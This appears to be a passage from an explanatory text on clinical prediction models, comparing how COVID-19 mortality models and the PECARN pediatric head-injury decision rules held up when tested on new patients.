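Several other COVID-19 models also got worse at new hospitals. *Comparison of in-hospital mortality risk prediction models from COVID-19* (El-Solh, Lawson and colleagues, 2020) tested four Chinese risk scores, none of them a decision tree, on 1,634 US veterans. Their AUCs fell from 0.77–0.92 on the original data to 0.63–0.72. The Chicago team's random forest for predicting deaths got worse even at the same hospital, where its AUC fell from 0.98 on its training patients to 0.84 on patients admitted a few months later.

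*Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that performed better on patients from elsewhere. It was a random forest trained on samples taken at admission from 1,352 Wuhan patients, of whom about 10% died. On 81 patients in Würzburg, Germany, it was more than 90% accurate and its AUC was above 0.85. However, 72 of those patients survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been 89% accurate. The AUC is better evidence, though it depends on only nine deaths. The result fits the view that timing and the share of deaths were important, but the larger sample or the different type of model could also explain it.

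The Wuhan tree's readability did make it easy to test. It needed three blood results and three thresholds, so researchers in several countries could check it within about a year. Galanter and colleagues found 41 published papers with relevant models but could apply only eight of the models to their patients, because many papers didn't give the numbers needed to calculate a prediction and others used features that the Chicago hospital hadn't recorded. A regression with published weights is just as easy to test as the tree, so the advantage comes more from complete publication than from using a tree, although a tree this small is hard to publish incompletely.

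### Six questions about a head injury

Children often arrive at emergency departments after a blow to the head. A CT scan can find dangerous bleeding, but it exposes the child to radiation, which slightly raises the risk of cancer. Researchers in the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) therefore tried to identify which children could safely go without a scan.

Kuppermann and colleagues (2009), in *Identification of children at very low risk of clinically-important brain injuries after head trauma*, enrolled 42,412 children at 25 North American emergency departments. All had arrived within 24 hours of the injury and were fully alert or nearly so. They used recursive partitioning, the method behind CART, to build one tree for children under two and another for older children.

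| Under 2 years | 2 to 17 years |
|---|---|
| Is the child's mental state altered? | Is the child's mental state altered? |
| Is there a scalp swelling other than on the forehead? | Did the child lose consciousness? |
| Did the child lose consciousness for five seconds or more? | Has the child vomited? |
| Was the cause severe, such as a long fall? | Was the cause severe, such as a long fall? |
| Can the doctor feel a possible skull fracture? | Are there signs of a fracture at the base of the skull? |
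| Does a parent say the child is acting abnormally? | Does the child have a severe headache? |

If all six answers are "no", the child is at very low risk and the rules advise against a scan. If the child has an altered mental state or signs of a fracture, the risk of an important injury is about 4%, and the rules recommend a scan. If the child has only the other signs, the risk is about 1%, and doctors may watch the child for a few hours instead.

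The researchers defined an important brain injury as one that led to death, brain surgery, more than 24 hours on a breathing tube, or at least two nights in hospital with an injury visible on CT. They found such an injury in 376 children, or 0.9%. They followed up children who went home without a scan, so they could still detect a missed injury.

### Testing the head-injury rules

Kuppermann and colleagues built the trees with 33,785 of the children and tested them on the remaining 8,627, who enrolled later. Babl and colleagues (2017) tested them in Australia and New Zealand, in *Accuracy of PECARN, CATCH, and CHALICE head injury decision rules in children*. Holmes and colleagues (2024) tested them again at six US emergency departments, in *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children presenting to the emergency department with blunt abdominal or minor head trauma*. Both studies were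 prospective, meaning they enrolled children as they arrived instead of using old records.

| Test | Children enrolled | Injuries caught, under 2 | Injuries caught, 2 and older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, 2009 | 8,627 | 25 of 25 | 61 of 63 |
| Australia and New Zealand, 2017 | 20,137 | 38 of 38 | 97 of 98 |
| United States, 2024 | 19,999 | 42 of 42 | 168 of 170 |

Together, the rules caught all 105 important injuries in the younger children and 326 of 331, or 98.5%, in the older ones. None of the children the rules missed in the 2009 and 2024 tests needed brain surgery. The repeated tests matter because the first one included only 25 injured children under two. A rule that misses one injury in ten would still catch all 25 about 7% of the time.

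Sensitivity, the share of injuries caught, is more informative here than overall accuracy because only about 1% of the children had an important injury.

The rules raise far more false alarms than the COVID-19 tree. In the original test, they flagged 3,651 children, only 86 of whom had an important injury. That is acceptable because a flag only prompts the doctor to consider the case further, whereas a prediction of death might affect who gets a ventilator. The rules could also have reduced scanning, since more than a fifth of the children who had a CT scan in that test were at very low risk.

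The rules may not improve on doctors' judgement, even though they catch nearly all the injuries. In a later analysis of the Australian and New Zealand data, Babl and colleagues found that doctors had identified 158 of 160 important injuries while scanning only about 8% of the children. In hospitals like these, scanning every child with a "yes" would greatly increase the number of scans. The rules probably help most where doctors scan many children as a precaution.

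### Why the results differed

| | COVID-19 tree | Head-injury rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cases used to build it | 245 | 33,785 |
| Bad outcomes among them | 110 | 288 |
| Time of the features | Last blood sample | First examination |
| Outcome | Death in hospital | Important brain injury |
| Share with the outcome | 45% | 0.9% |
| Test before publication | 110 patients, 13 deaths | 8,627 children, 88 injuries |

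The PECARN study had 138 times as many cases as the Wuhan tree but fewer than three times as many bad outcomes, so sample size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. How the researchers chose cases probably mattered more. PECARN enrolled the ordinary mix of children for whom doctors make this decision, while the Wuhan data overrepresented people who were dying.

The PECARN features were also available when doctors needed them. Doctors recorded them on a standard form before they knew the result of any scan. A second doctor independently examined some of the children, and the researchers kept only signs on which the doctors agreed reasonably well. This directly checked whether "altered mental state" means much the same to different people. Nobody did an equivalent check of the methods of measuring LDH before publishing the COVID-19 threshold.

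Deaths from COVID-19 depended on treatments that improved within months and on whether a hospital had free beds, whereas the link between a skull fracture and a brain injury changes much less. PECARN's outcome depends partly on medical habits because it includes some hospital stays, but requiring two nights in hospital and a visible injury is a fairly strict standard.

PECARN spent more than two years enrolling children, but the COVID-19 researchers had good reason to hurry. A hospital in an epidemic can't wait that long, but it can test a published tree on its own recent admissions before acting on the predictions. If it has the three blood test results and the outcome for each patient, it can do this in a spreadsheet, perhaps in an afternoon.

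The printed PECARN questions don't show whether doctors answered them before the scans. If doctors had filled in the forms afterwards, a visible fracture on the CT might have led some to record that they had felt one, and the rules would have seemed more accurate than they were.
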